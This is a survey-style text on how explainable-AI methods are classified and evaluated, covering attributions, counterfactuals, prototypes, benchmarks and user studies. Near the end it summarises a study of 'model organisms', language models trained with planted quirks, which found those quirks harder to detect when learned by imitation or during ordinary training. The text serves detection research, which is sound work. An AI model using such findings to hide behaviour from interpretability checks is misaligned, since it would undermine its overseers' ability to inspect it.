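A readable surrogate can be quite inaccurate. In *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2022) explained a model that predicts flight delays, and LIME's surrogate differed from the model's predictions by 8.6 minutes on average. SHAP's attributions added up to the predictions almost exactly, but completeness guarantees that, so it isn't evidence that each attribution is right. Ahmed and colleagues also built a model that averages the delays of the three most similar past flights. Those flights are the model's explanation, so explanations by example can be intrinsic as well as post hoc.

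The prototype network ProtoPNet adds up similarity scores to reach its output, so the scores are intrinsic to the model. The heat map shown beside them isn't, because software makes it by enlarging a coarse grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, and the network doesn't use the enlarged map. The explanation "this crest looks like that crest" therefore combines an exact number with a post-hoc guess about where in the photograph it came from.

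*A written chain of reasoning.* Reasons that a language model writes after its answer are post-hoc, because they can't have contributed to that answer. Reasoning written before the answer is harder to classify. It is part of the computation, because the model takes its own earlier text as input, but so are attention weights, and those can be useless as explanations. If the reasoning mentions a missed payment and the model still refuses the loan after someone deletes that step, the step was not the reason. Written reasoning should count as an intrinsic explanation, rather than another output that needs explaining, only if editing the steps changes the answer as the text implies.

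### Rival taxonomies

There are many other classifications. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) reviews more than 70 surveys of the field, most of them from 2019 to 2021.

Several surveys class counterfactuals as example-based explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) defines this category as methods that use particular instances from the dataset. FACE fits this definition because it returns real past applicants. But most counterfactual methods make up new values, and perhaps nobody in the lender's records has an income of 65, one missed payment and two years in the job. The same survey says that counterfactual methods don't need access to the data, which is hard to reconcile with its definition.

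*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) avoids the problem with a definition that allows a method to generate its examples. The definition is consistent but odd for a review of privacy, where it matters a great deal whether a record belongs to a real person or was generated.

*EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, distinguishes examples by how they relate to the case being explained. Similar examples share the case's features regardless of output, typical examples share its output regardless of features, and counterfactual examples have similar features but a different output. *EUCA* also notes that a counterfactual can be presented as a feature or a rule. For instance, the same counterfactual can be shown as the feature "an income of £65,000", as a complete form with that income filled in, or as the rule "approve if income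 is at least £65,000 and the rest is unchanged". Classifying counterfactuals as examples therefore reflects just one way of presenting them.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, classifies the steps of a method instead of the method. GFGE, the General Framework for Generating Explanations, has five roles:

- data interpretation: what the features mean and which of them can change;
- model interpretation: reading a mechanism that the model itself uses;
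- output interpretation: recording what the model returns;
- post-hoc analysis: any further search, fitting or calculation;
- aggregation: choosing the findings and putting them into words for a particular audience.

The framework records the source, assumptions and limitations of each claim in an explanation. For the declined applicant, a search finds the income of £65,000 (post-hoc analysis), the model approves the application at that income (output interpretation), and the lender puts the figure in a letter (aggregation). If nobody has checked whether the applicant could earn that much, the framework marks the claim that a higher income is a remedy as unresolved.

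This describes hybrid methods better than a single label does. In one hybrid that Zhong describes, software computes SHAP values and then searches for a counterfactual by changing the highest-scoring features first. That is two post-hoc steps in a fixed order, but a conventional taxonomy would have to call the hybrid either an attribution or a counterfactual. GFGE also classifies LIME the same way, since it separates rules the model uses from rules somebody fitted afterwards.

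However, the framework is so flexible that its success is hard to judge. A role may repeat or stay empty, and anything that doesn't fit can be recorded as unresolved, so few methods could provide evidence against it. Zhong compared it with two rival frameworks on only three methods, chosen for their variety, and did all the coding alone. He proposes that independent coders classify unfamiliar methods and report how often they agree. He also stresses that a complete record of how an explanation was produced doesn't show that the explanation is faithful or that anyone understands it.

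## How explanations of different kinds are tested now

Zhong's framework records how an explanation came about, but researchers still have to test whether it is faithful or useful. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected 362 publications that introduced a measure of explanation quality or a new version of one. They left out tests that need human participants and merged similar measures, which left 41 measures. For each one, they noted which kinds of explanation researchers had already used it on and which others it might suit.

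| Kind of explanation | Measures already used on it | Measures used or adaptable |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 25 | 25 |
| Examples, including counterfactuals and prototypes | 15 | 25 |
| Surrogates | 11 | 21 |
| Concept explanations | 6 | 22 |
| Explanations in ordinary language | 2 | 17 |

Many measures are counted in more than one row. Dembinsky and colleagues think 15 of them could suit all five kinds of explanation, but their table lists none that researchers have used on all five.

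Tests of faithfulness are especially specific to particular kinds of explanation. Deletion tests that follow an explanation's own ranking appear in 75 of the publications, and researchers have used them on feature attributions and concepts. Checking that a counterfactual receives the promised output (18 publications) works only for examples, and comparing a surrogate's outputs with the model's (34 publications) works only for surrogates. Measures of length and running time are used for attributions, examples and surrogates, but they don't show whether an explanation is correct.

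The most common measure, found in 119 publications, compares an explanation with a known right answer. The answer may come from artificial data or from people who have marked what they consider important. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that comparing explanations with people's marks tends to test plausibility. They also left out models that people can read directly, but think many of the measures for surrogates would work for those too.

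### Benchmarks for one kind at a time

A benchmark applies the same measures to many methods on the same data, and usually covers one kind of explanation. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) compared six feature attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on tabular data. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) uses more than 50 datasets but also tests only attributions. It also describes Quantus, a software library with 37 measures, mainly for attributions.

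Even for attributions, it is hard to build a test with a known right answer. Suppose that artificial data have four features, A, B, C and D, and that only A and B determine the label. If C is closely correlated with A, and D with B, a network may learn to use C and D and still be accurate. A faithful explanation would then name C and D, and the benchmark would count it as wrong. Agarwal and colleagues therefore generate artificial data with independent features, so that an accurate model has to use the intended ones. This makes the answers reliable, but the data are unlike a real loan file, in which income, age and years in the job tend to rise together.

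Klein, Lüth and colleagues built a much larger benchmark, LATEC, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). It applies 20 measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity to 17 methods that produce saliency maps for images and 3D data. They ranked the methods under each measure and checked whether measures of the same property gave a method similar ranks. For occlusion and three other methods, the ranks were significantly closer together than random ranks in only about 27% of cases, compared with 10% expected by chance. For a few methods, such as Expected Gradients (a relative of integrated gradients that averages over many reference inputs), the measures agreed in a large majority of cases.

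Agreement between measures can also be misleading. LATEC's three measures of complexity rarely disagreed, and all three rated the smooth patches of Grad-CAM as more complex than maps made of scattered pixels. Klein and colleagues found this implausible when they looked at the maps. They traced it to a shared flaw: each measure treats every pixel separately, so it rates the map that uses the fewest pixels as the simplest, wherever those pixels lie.

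*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for counterfactual explanations, compares 11 methods, including DiCE, FACE and the original search by Wachter and colleagues. One measure is the success rate, the share of people for whom a method finds an input that gets the desired output. Most methods had a success rate at or near 100%.

One exception is Wachter and colleagues' search, which succeeded for only half the people when the model was a neural network that predicts incomes. Another is AR-LIME, which fits a LIME surrogate to the network and searches the surrogate instead. It succeeded for 28% of people on the income data and 7% on a credit dataset. An input can easily cross the surrogate's boundary without crossing the network's, which probably accounts for many of the failures. It can't account for all of them, because the same solver succeeded for only 52% and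 39% of people when the model was a logistic regression, which needs no surrogate.

### Why the scores do not compare

A success rate of 100% for a counterfactual method and a deletion score of 0.8 for an attribution method don't show which method explains a model better. The counterfactual method searches until it finds an input with the desired output, so its success rate measures whether the search met its own stopping condition. Dembinsky and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The success rate is still worth reporting, as AR-LIME's results show, but only to compare counterfactual methods with each other.

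A tester could try to compare both kinds of explanation by counting how many features must change before the model changes its decision. The declined applicant's three attributions, measured against the average applicant, are equal, so the tester may start with any feature. The lender still refuses after one or two features are set to their averages, and approves only after all three are. A counterfactual with an income of 65 changes only one feature.

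The counterfactual's apparent win over the attributions, by three features to one, depends on the replacement values. The search chose the counterfactual's value because it leads to approval, whereas the attributions were tested with the average. If the tester also replaces the counterfactual's income with the average, the lender refuses. No choice of replacement value is neutral, because the values are part of what makes an explanation a counterfactual.

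Ordinary deletion tests raise the opposite difficulty, since they need a ranking of all the features. The counterfactual at 65 changes only income, so it doesn't rank the other two. Mothilal and colleagues' method would produce a ranking by counting how often a set of counterfactuals changes each feature. But the deletion test would then be evaluating those counts, so a poor result could mean either that the counterfactuals were bad or that converting them to a ranking lost what was good about them.

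Intrinsically interpretable models have a different advantage. The lender's points card is both the model and its explanation, so it scores perfectly on any measure of agreement between the two. A surrogate that matches a neural network on 95% of applicants scores lower, although the network might predict repayment better. For interpretable models, Dembinsky and colleagues suggest measuring predictive performance instead of faithfulness. This is sensible when choosing a model, but it doesn't test the explanation, because a card could predict repayment well even if nobody at the lender understood it.

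Comparing different kinds of explanation therefore requires a task that all of them are supposed to help with, such as predicting the model's outputs or spotting its mistakes.

### An early test with students

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, with a different explanation and dataset the second time, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. The models were two small neural networks. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000.

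The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME's weights for the most important words or columns;
- an anchor, which is a rule such that inputs meeting it nearly always get the same output;
- the most similar prototype, from a network built to classify by resemblance to prototypes;
- a path of small edits that leads from the input to a counterfactual;
- a combination of the other four.

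In the first type of test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the second type, they saw an input, its true label and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do with an altered version. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original output.

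Hase and Bansal designed their tests to prevent shortcuts. Students never saw explanations for the inputs whose outputs they had to predict, because LIME, for instance, would have revealed the answer. Half of the model's outputs were wrong, so students gained nothing by judging the review themselves. Before seeing explanations, students were right about 63% of the time on text and 71% on tables. The figures below show how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. Each prediction counts twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

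| Explanation | Text | Tables | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.25** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.53** |
| Path to a counterfactual | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons and a 5% threshold, about one would appear significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect, and neither result would survive a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The margins of error were around ten points, so although the path to a counterfactual had no clear effect, its true effect on tabular data could have been anywhere from a loss of five points to a gain of fifteen.

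Accuracy on altered inputs rose with every kind of explanation, by six points on average. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, arguing that nothing else differed between the two rounds. But the students were doing the task for the second time, and no group repeated it without explanations, so practice may account for part of the 9.53-point gain with prototypes. Practice evidently didn't help with new inputs, where the average change was close to zero.

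One example from the study shows why explanations of an original input may not carry over to an altered one. The model had rated a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, but its output became negative when an edit replaced that word and others. The anchor for the original review was the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied and did not show how the model would respond without that word. The path to a counterfactual ended in a different negative sentence, and students could not tell whether this sentence resembled the edited review in the ways that affected the model's output. A counterfactual shows one point across the decision boundary, which is less useful for judging other points. Only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right.

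Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. LIME and the combination received the highest ratings. A rating one point higher was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points, so the ratings did not clearly indicate whether an explanation had helped. The combination was rated highly but produced no definite gain on any of the four measures.

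The experiment's findings about particular methods are now mainly of historical interest. Its networks were tiny by present standards, it included no concept attribution, and the prototypes came from a separate network, so students who saw them were partly working with a different model. Its design is more useful today, because people can be asked to predict what a model will do next whether they are shown a rule, a list of weights or a counterfactual.

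### Turning every explanation into a list of parts

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, looked for an automatic way to compare explanations. They generated 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the software can redraw any bird without one of these parts. The main objection to ordinary deletion tests is that they give the network images unlike those it was trained on. *FunnyBirds* avoids this problem because its training images include birds with missing parts.

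To compare different kinds of explanation, Hesse and colleagues convert each one into an importance score for every part. For a heat map, they add up the attributions that fall on the beak, on the wings and so on. They then remove the parts one at a time, record how far the score for the species drops, and compute

correctness = ½ + ½ × (rank correlation between the importance scores and the drops)

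averaged over the test images. If an explanation puts the beak first and the wings second, when removing the wings has the larger effect, and gets the order of the other three parts right, the rank correlation is 0.9 and the correctness is 0.95. Random scores would average 0.5. Other measures check whether the parts marked as important are enough to preserve the output, and whether explanations for two different species pick out different parts.

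Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, had the best overall score. They suggest this is because a heat map matches how BagNet works. Among methods that work on any network, integrated gradients did best on average. ProtoPNet, the prototype network, did poorly at ranking the parts and distinguishing between species. Every method was weak on correctness, so explanations that found the right parts still tended to be wrong about how much each part mattered.

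Converting each explanation into importance scores for parts of the image makes the comparison possible, but it also limits what the comparison can detect. These scores are feature attributions, with parts in place of pixels. ProtoPNet's explanation is that a beak in the image looks like a certain beak from the training images, and the conversion keeps the beak's location but discards the resemblance. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that comparing different types in this way "is not absolutely fair" and doubt that any single score could determine which method is best.

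They therefore tested prototypes separately, by checking whether the patch in the new image and the patch in the prototype showed the same part of the bird. The parts were the same in only 510 of 1,000 matches. About a quarter of the patches from the new images contained no part of the bird, and almost a fifth contained four or five parts, so many of ProtoPNet's comparisons would make little sense to a person.

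*FunnyBirds* also tests counterfactuals separately, using a method that swaps pieces of the network's activations between images of two species until the label changes, then highlights where the pieces came from. Hesse and colleagues counted swaps between different parts, such as an eye for a neck. They found an average of 1.65 per pair when the birds differed in one part and faced the same way, and 2.75 when they differed in about four. These swaps may still be faithful, because they do change the network's label, so the count tests whether the explanations make sense to people. It isn't on the same scale as the part scores, so *FunnyBirds* can't rank counterfactuals against heat maps. None of the 24 combinations used concept attribution, although beaks and wings would be natural concepts.

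### Heat maps against prototypes

Researchers can also compare explanations by having people make the same decision with each one. *HIVE* (Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) did this for four methods, in 19 studies with 50 people each. (Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, is a different researcher.) Grad-CAM produces heat maps for an ordinary network, and BagNet produces them from its own computation. The other two methods are prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the second of which is a decision tree that checks at each branch whether the image contains a certain prototype.

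In one task, people saw one output and its explanation and judged whether the output was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the species they thought was correct. The species were unnamed, so people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. These are the results for photographs of birds.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
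| Believed the model when it was right | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed the model when it was wrong | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the right species when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the right species when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

With every kind of explanation, people accepted the model's answer more often than not, even when it was wrong. The third row, where Grad-CAM looks most useful, covers only cases where the model was right, so simply accepting the model's answer would have been correct every time. When the model was wrong and help would have been valuable, people using Grad-CAM did about as well as guessing (25%).

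BagNet's result suggests that intrinsic explanations are not always easy to read. BagNet chooses the species with the strongest heat map, so to predict its output a person only has to find the reddest of four heat maps. People did this correctly 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The heat maps matched the computation exactly, but they looked too similar for people to tell apart.

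Kim and colleagues had to simplify how they presented prototype networks before testing them with people. ProtoTree has 511 branches and takes up to ten steps to reach an answer, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so the researchers showed participants the earlier steps and asked them to make only the last two decisions. For ProtoPNet, they left out the similarity scores and weights and asked participants to rate each resemblance themselves. Participants' ratings barely correlated with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06) and did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's.

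*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to this design, arguing that people are unreliable when they rate vague ideas such as similarity on a fine-grained scale, and that hiding the scores and sorting the prototypes by species departs from how the models decide. The second point is fair, since a person who can't see the scores can't follow ProtoPNet's arithmetic. But the pilot studies suggest that showing everything would have worked no better. If people can use a readable model only after researchers have simplified it, the simplified version is a post-hoc explanation too, and somebody should test how faithful it is.

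*HIVE* also had no group without explanations. Kim and colleagues reasoned that people could only guess without names or explanations, so they compared the results with chance. This comparison shows whether an explanation contains any usable information, but not whether it improves on what people could do with the photograph and a list of species. *HIVE* did not test counterfactuals or concept attributions. The tasks also differed somewhat across the four methods, because ProtoTree's users made branching decisions while users of the other three compared four finished explanations.

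Participants still valued the explanations. They would give them up only for a model that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. Automatic measures could not replace the experiment. Kim and colleagues checked three measures of how well a Grad-CAM heat map locates the object and found almost no relation between these and people's confidence in the model's output.

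### The same explanation on different tasks

Results like these may depend on the task as much as on the explanation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on feature attributions with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. According to Kim and colleagues, participants first learned from example outputs with explanations, then predicted the model's output for new images without explanations. This design resembles the first of Hase and Bansal's tests and prevents participants from reading the answer off the explanation.

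The usefulness of individual attribution methods varied widely between the three scenarios. A method's ranking in one scenario is therefore weak evidence of its ranking in another, and results from *HIVE*'s bird photographs or Hase and Bansal's income table may not carry over to medical images. Colin and colleagues tested only feature attributions, but concluded that further small improvements to them would not be enough and that people need explanations that give a different type of information.

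Fel's later experiments with CRAFT tested that idea. Concepts helped people on some tasks but not others, so the variation that Colin and colleagues found within one kind of explanation also appears between kinds. A study with a single task could have supported either side, depending on the task.

More recent benchmarks compare explanations on a common task that needs neither participants nor heat maps. In LIBERTy, from 2026, counterfactuals written by a language model and concept-based methods both had to estimate how changing one concept would affect a model's output, as explanation methods had done earlier in CEBaB. This makes faithfulness easier to compare, because the explanations keep more of their own form than they do in FunnyBirds and the estimates are checked against the model's behaviour. The task doesn't measure usefulness, since an estimate of 0.3 can be accurate even if a refused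 applicant wouldn't understand where it came from.

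## What an evaluation covering all of them would need

Researchers could extend LIBERTy's task to every kind of explanation, but the failures of earlier comparisons suggest that such a test would need several safeguards.

### A question, a user and a shared task

The reasons for declining the applicant depend on the reference input, so a tester can't grade an attribution without knowing which question the applicant asked. An evaluation therefore has to start from a stated question and user. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) includes both when it defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal.

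Few researchers are this specific. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the researchers checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22. They also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, and 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

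Without a stated question, testers can give the same explanation opposite grades. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model has to allow for that. Suppose that it computes

score = pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

Age alone does not help predict who has the disease, but it affects the score. Haufe and colleagues call such an input a suppressor variable, because the model uses it only to remove irrelevant variation from another input. They report that LIME, integrated gradients, Shapley values and counterfactuals can all mark suppressors as important, and that linear and additive models can give them large weights. They count this as a failure, since a doctor might conclude that age is a sign of the disease. But the weight on age is correct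 for someone who wants to know what the model computes.

The example also shows why the tester has to specify the intervention. A 40-year-old with a pressure of 130 has a score of 10. Changing only the age on the form to 60 lowers the score to 0. If the person actually ages 20 years, their pressure will typically rise to 140 and the score will stay at 10.

Both counterfactuals and attributions can be tested on how well they predict the model's output after a specified intervention. Guide Labs' five conditions already require developers to name the interventions whose effects an attribution should predict.

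### Planted mechanisms

A tester can find the right answer to any such query by running the model, but it is harder to know which queries to ask. Suppose a lender's network has learned to refuse everyone under 21, and 1% of applicants are that young. An explanation that omits this rule could still be right about 99% of randomly chosen applicants. A tester who planted the rule would know to ask about applicants under 21.

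Existing benchmarks usually build the correct explanation into the data. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) collects several such image datasets. In one, a T-shaped pattern near the top left marks one class and an L-shaped pattern near the bottom right marks the other. In another, brain scans of healthy adults contain artificial lesions, and the model has to tell regular lesions from irregular ones. The correct explanation is the set of pixels in the shapes or lesions. Clark and colleagues report that popular attribution methods often score little or no better than random.

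But a network may not use all the information in the data. It can separate the two classes by detecting only the T, because an image without a T must contain an L. An explanation that correctly highlights only the T could then score about 50% on precision, the share of top-ranked pixels that lie in either shape. Clark and colleagues therefore also measure the share of total attribution that falls on the shapes, and this explanation would score 100% on that measure. A network might also use background pixels to correct for brightness, as the medical model uses age. *EXACT* would count those pixels as errors even though the network uses them.

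Testers can avoid both problems by building the mechanism into the model, as in the loan formula. If they train a network instead, they can change the inputs one at a time to confirm that it learned the intended rule. They would also have to accept more than one form of answer. *EXACT* accepts only a score for each pixel, which rules out counterfactuals and points cards.

### From an explanation to a prediction

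Nobody can make a prediction from an attribution of −0.4 without knowing how to use it. A fair test needs a simple rule for each kind of explanation that turns it into predictions without querying the model. The rule should also keep the explanation's main content, which *FunnyBirds* discarded for prototypes. Researchers should publish the rules before they see any results. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that people can adjust an evaluation's settings until they get the outcome they want.

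A computer should apply the rule, and people should answer the same queries from the same explanation. The computer's score shows how much information the explanation contains, and the people's score shows how much of it they can use. BagNet's heat maps would score far better with the computer than with people.

### Controls and limits

Neither *HIVE* nor Hase and Bansal's experiment had a separate group without explanations, so neither could show exactly how much the explanations added. An evaluation should therefore include a group that answers the same queries without explanations.

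Another group should get a random explanation that looks like a real one, such as attributions shuffled among the features or a random concept direction. A comparison like this revealed how little some common tests of sparse autoencoders show.

An evaluation could also include a tougher control. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) object that researchers mostly compare interpretability methods with one another, and want them compared with ordinary techniques too. These may include rewording the prompt to change a language model's behaviour, or experimenting with a model to predict its outputs. A third group could spend the same amount of time running queries of their own choice, excluding those in the test. If they predicted the model better than people who had read an explanation, the explanation would not have been worth reading.

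Every group needs the same limits on length and time. Without them, a full printout of a network's parameters would be the best explanation, because a computer could work out every output from it. People would also lose time on needlessly long explanations, as they did with the longer lists of concepts. The limit should cover anything readers need in order to use the explanation, such as the reference input.

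### Concept names and replacement models

People disagreed about whether one of ACE's clusters showed a person or a face, and these names lead to different predictions about a photograph of someone seen from behind. To check a name, researchers could give it to people who haven't seen the cluster and ask them to mark which new inputs contain the concept. They could then compare the marks with the model's values for the concept, for weak examples as well as strong ones. This could also reveal leakage, because if there were any, the model's values would vary with the label even among inputs people had marked the same way.

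Readable models need a separate accuracy check, because people may be able to predict a bad model's decisions perfectly. If the declined applicant earned £65,000, they would get only four of the five points needed on the simpler version of the lender's points card. Anyone with that card could correctly predict the refusal, but the original formula would approve the loan. A lender that replaces its model with a readable one should therefore report how much accuracy it loses in predicting who repays.

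### The protocol applied to the loan

Three changes to the declined applicant's form make a small test. The original form has an income of 40, one missed payment and two years in the job, and the reader knows the lender refused it. A dash means the query can't be answered from the explanation.

| Explanation | Rule for using it | Income 65 | No missed payment | No missed payment, 4 years in job |
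|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model's actual output* | | *Approve* | *Refuse* | *Approve* |
| Nearest counterfactual | Use only the stated change | – | – | Approve |
| Nearest counterfactual | Expect refusal for any smaller change | – | Refuse | Approve |
| Attributions | Changing a feature cancels its attribution | Refuse (wrong) | Refuse | Refuse (wrong) |
| Attributions | Work out the weights from the reference | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
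| Points card | Add up the points | Approve | Refuse | Approve |

The nearest counterfactual is an applicant with no missed payments and four years in the job, which is the third query. The second query makes only one of those two changes, so it is closer to the original application. A reader can infer that the lender would refuse the second query only if they know that the counterfactual is the nearest one, not just that it would be approved. An income of 65 is further away than the counterfactual, so the reader can't infer what the lender would decide in that case.

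The attributions are −0.4 for each feature. If readers assume that changing a feature can add only 0.4 to the score, they will expect a refusal every time. They can recover the weights if they know that the model is linear and that the reference is the average applicant. If they also know the applicant's score of −1.0 and the pass mark of 0, they can get all three queries right. The assumption of linearity could easily be false for a neural network, and the attributions wouldn't reveal this.

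The points card gives totals of 20, 18 and 20, and the applicant needs 20. Readers need only four numbers from the card, but eight from the attribution explanation: three attributions, three reference values, a score and a pass mark.

The controls show that three queries are far too few. Someone who answered "approve" every time would get two right. Shuffled attributions do at least as well. Measured against the applicant who barely qualified, the true attributions are −0.2 for income, −0.8 for missed payments and −0.1 for years in the job. Of the five wrong ways to assign these numbers to the features, one still gets all three queries right and the other four get two. Measured against the average applicant, the three attributions are equal, so shuffling them changes nothing and can't serve as a control. An adequate test would need hundreds of queries, with equal numbers of approvals and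 refusals and many cases close to the boundary.

A concept explanation would need to include how edits to the form change the concept before it could be tested this way. Suppose the lender's model contains an internal value that researchers have named "reliability", equal to 0.1 × years in job − 0.8 × missed payments. The explanation might be only that reliability contributes −0.6 to the applicant's score, which isn't enough to answer any of the queries. If the explanation also included the formula, the reader could work out that removing the missed payment raises reliability from −0.6 to 0.2. The score then rises by 0.8 to −0.2, and the lender refuses.

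A TCAV score is even further from a prediction, since it gives only the share of inputs for which a concept has a positive effect. To include TCAV in the evaluation, a tester would need to know how much of the concept a particular input contains and how large the concept's effect is. For images and text, the tester also has to produce the changed input. FunnyBirds and CEBaB provide such inputs, but most datasets offer no way to change one concept alone.

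### Objections to a common test

Attributions, counterfactuals and readable models answer different questions, so a single score could mislead. The nearest counterfactual doesn't show what happens at an income of 65, but an applicant who wants the smallest sufficient change may not care. Prediction tests also can't settle some questions, such as how to divide credit between inputs, because these aren't about what the model will do. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while Shapley values give each input half. One possible rule for turning these attributions into predictions is that resetting an input to 0 lowers the output by that input's attribution. Under this rule, integrated gradients predicts an output of 0 after resetting x₁ and 1 after resetting x₂, while Shapley values predict 0.5 in both cases. Resetting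 either input actually lowers the output from 1 to 0. The errors add up to 1 for both methods, but if the tester squares them first, the total is 0.5 for Shapley values and 1 for integrated gradients.

The rule for making predictions may also favour one kind of explanation. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, published a rule for feature attributions. It searches for a small change, limited to the features that the attribution selects, that alters the model's decision. The attribution's score is

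share of decisions changed / average distance

The rule's scores correlated well with the right answers when Ge and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, whose weights are known. But for the declined applicant, an attribution would score 1/2.0 = 0.5 for selecting years in the job and 1/2.5 = 0.4 for selecting income. It would score 0 for selecting the missed payment, because removing that isn't enough for approval. Yet the missed payment has the largest attribution when the baseline is the applicant who barely qualified. The rule treats importance as a counterfactual does, so it penalises an attribution that correctly answers a different question.

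Counterfactuals can suffer from a bad rule too. Readers who expect each new form to get the same decision as the original or the counterfactual, whichever is closer, would get the first two queries wrong. One remedy is to let supporters of each kind of explanation submit their own rule in advance, within a fixed length. Testers would then apply the same rule to random explanations. If it did just as well with those, the predictions must be coming from the rule. This wouldn't make the rules neutral, but everyone could see how much the results depended on them.

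The most serious objection seems to be that planted models may not resemble real ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied "model organisms", language models that researchers train to behave oddly to test whether interpretability methods detect the odd behaviour. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

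How easily interpretability methods found a quirk still depended heavily on how the model had been trained to have it. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly on the quirk, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's outputs. Quirks were also often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into a stage of the model's ordinary training, which is more realistic. The ranking of training methods by how hard they made quirks to find varied from quirk to quirk.

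A good result on one planted model is therefore weak evidence about any other. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing on models built in many different ways. This test also needs models whose mechanisms are known, but Szablewski and colleagues planted a behaviour and don't know the mechanism that produces it. Mechanisms built by hand give more certain answers but are even less like those of a real network. Failures on planted models are more informative than successes. Haufe and colleagues point out that benchmarks with known answers can only partly validate a method, but can expose a bad one through counterexamples.

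Finally, an evaluation would need separate tests of whether an explanation helps people predict a model, contest a refusal or repair the model. In the apartment-price experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes, so a test of prediction alone would have ranked their explanation first.

### Correctness, usefulness or models

Recent position papers disagree about what researchers should measure first. Haufe and colleagues put formal correctness first. They propose that researchers find out what users need to know and state it as a precise problem before designing a method. Researchers would then test the method theoretically and on data with known answers. Haufe and colleagues don't accept human judgement as the only test, because an expert may reject a correct explanation that relies on a pattern nobody has noticed.

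Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible, though they accept that exploratory research can be valuable without an immediate use. If a finding is supposed to help developers repair a model, researchers should try the repair, compare it with simpler methods and check that it hasn't damaged the model's other abilities. This standard is harder to meet by accident than a faithfulness score, but it can't replace one, because an explanation might lead a lender to a better model by luck and still misdescribe the old one.

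Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, try to connect the two. They would use an automatic measure only after experiments had shown that it predicts how well people do on a particular task. They reject a single universal benchmark because doctors and auditors have different tasks. But Srinivas (2026), one of the paper's authors, hopes in a personal commentary, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, that the field will eventually agree on a shared challenge like ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that became the standard measure of progress in computer vision. These positions are compatible if the tests share a format but have different queries for different uses. The organisers would have to keep the queries secret, or developers would tune their methods to them.

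Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) propose measuring models instead of explanation methods. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, they argue that researchers have put most of their effort into building and comparing explanation methods and little into asking whether models are becoming easier to understand. They think researchers have to test directly whether people can understand a model, not infer it, and they want independent evaluators to do the testing rather than experts who already know what they expect to see.

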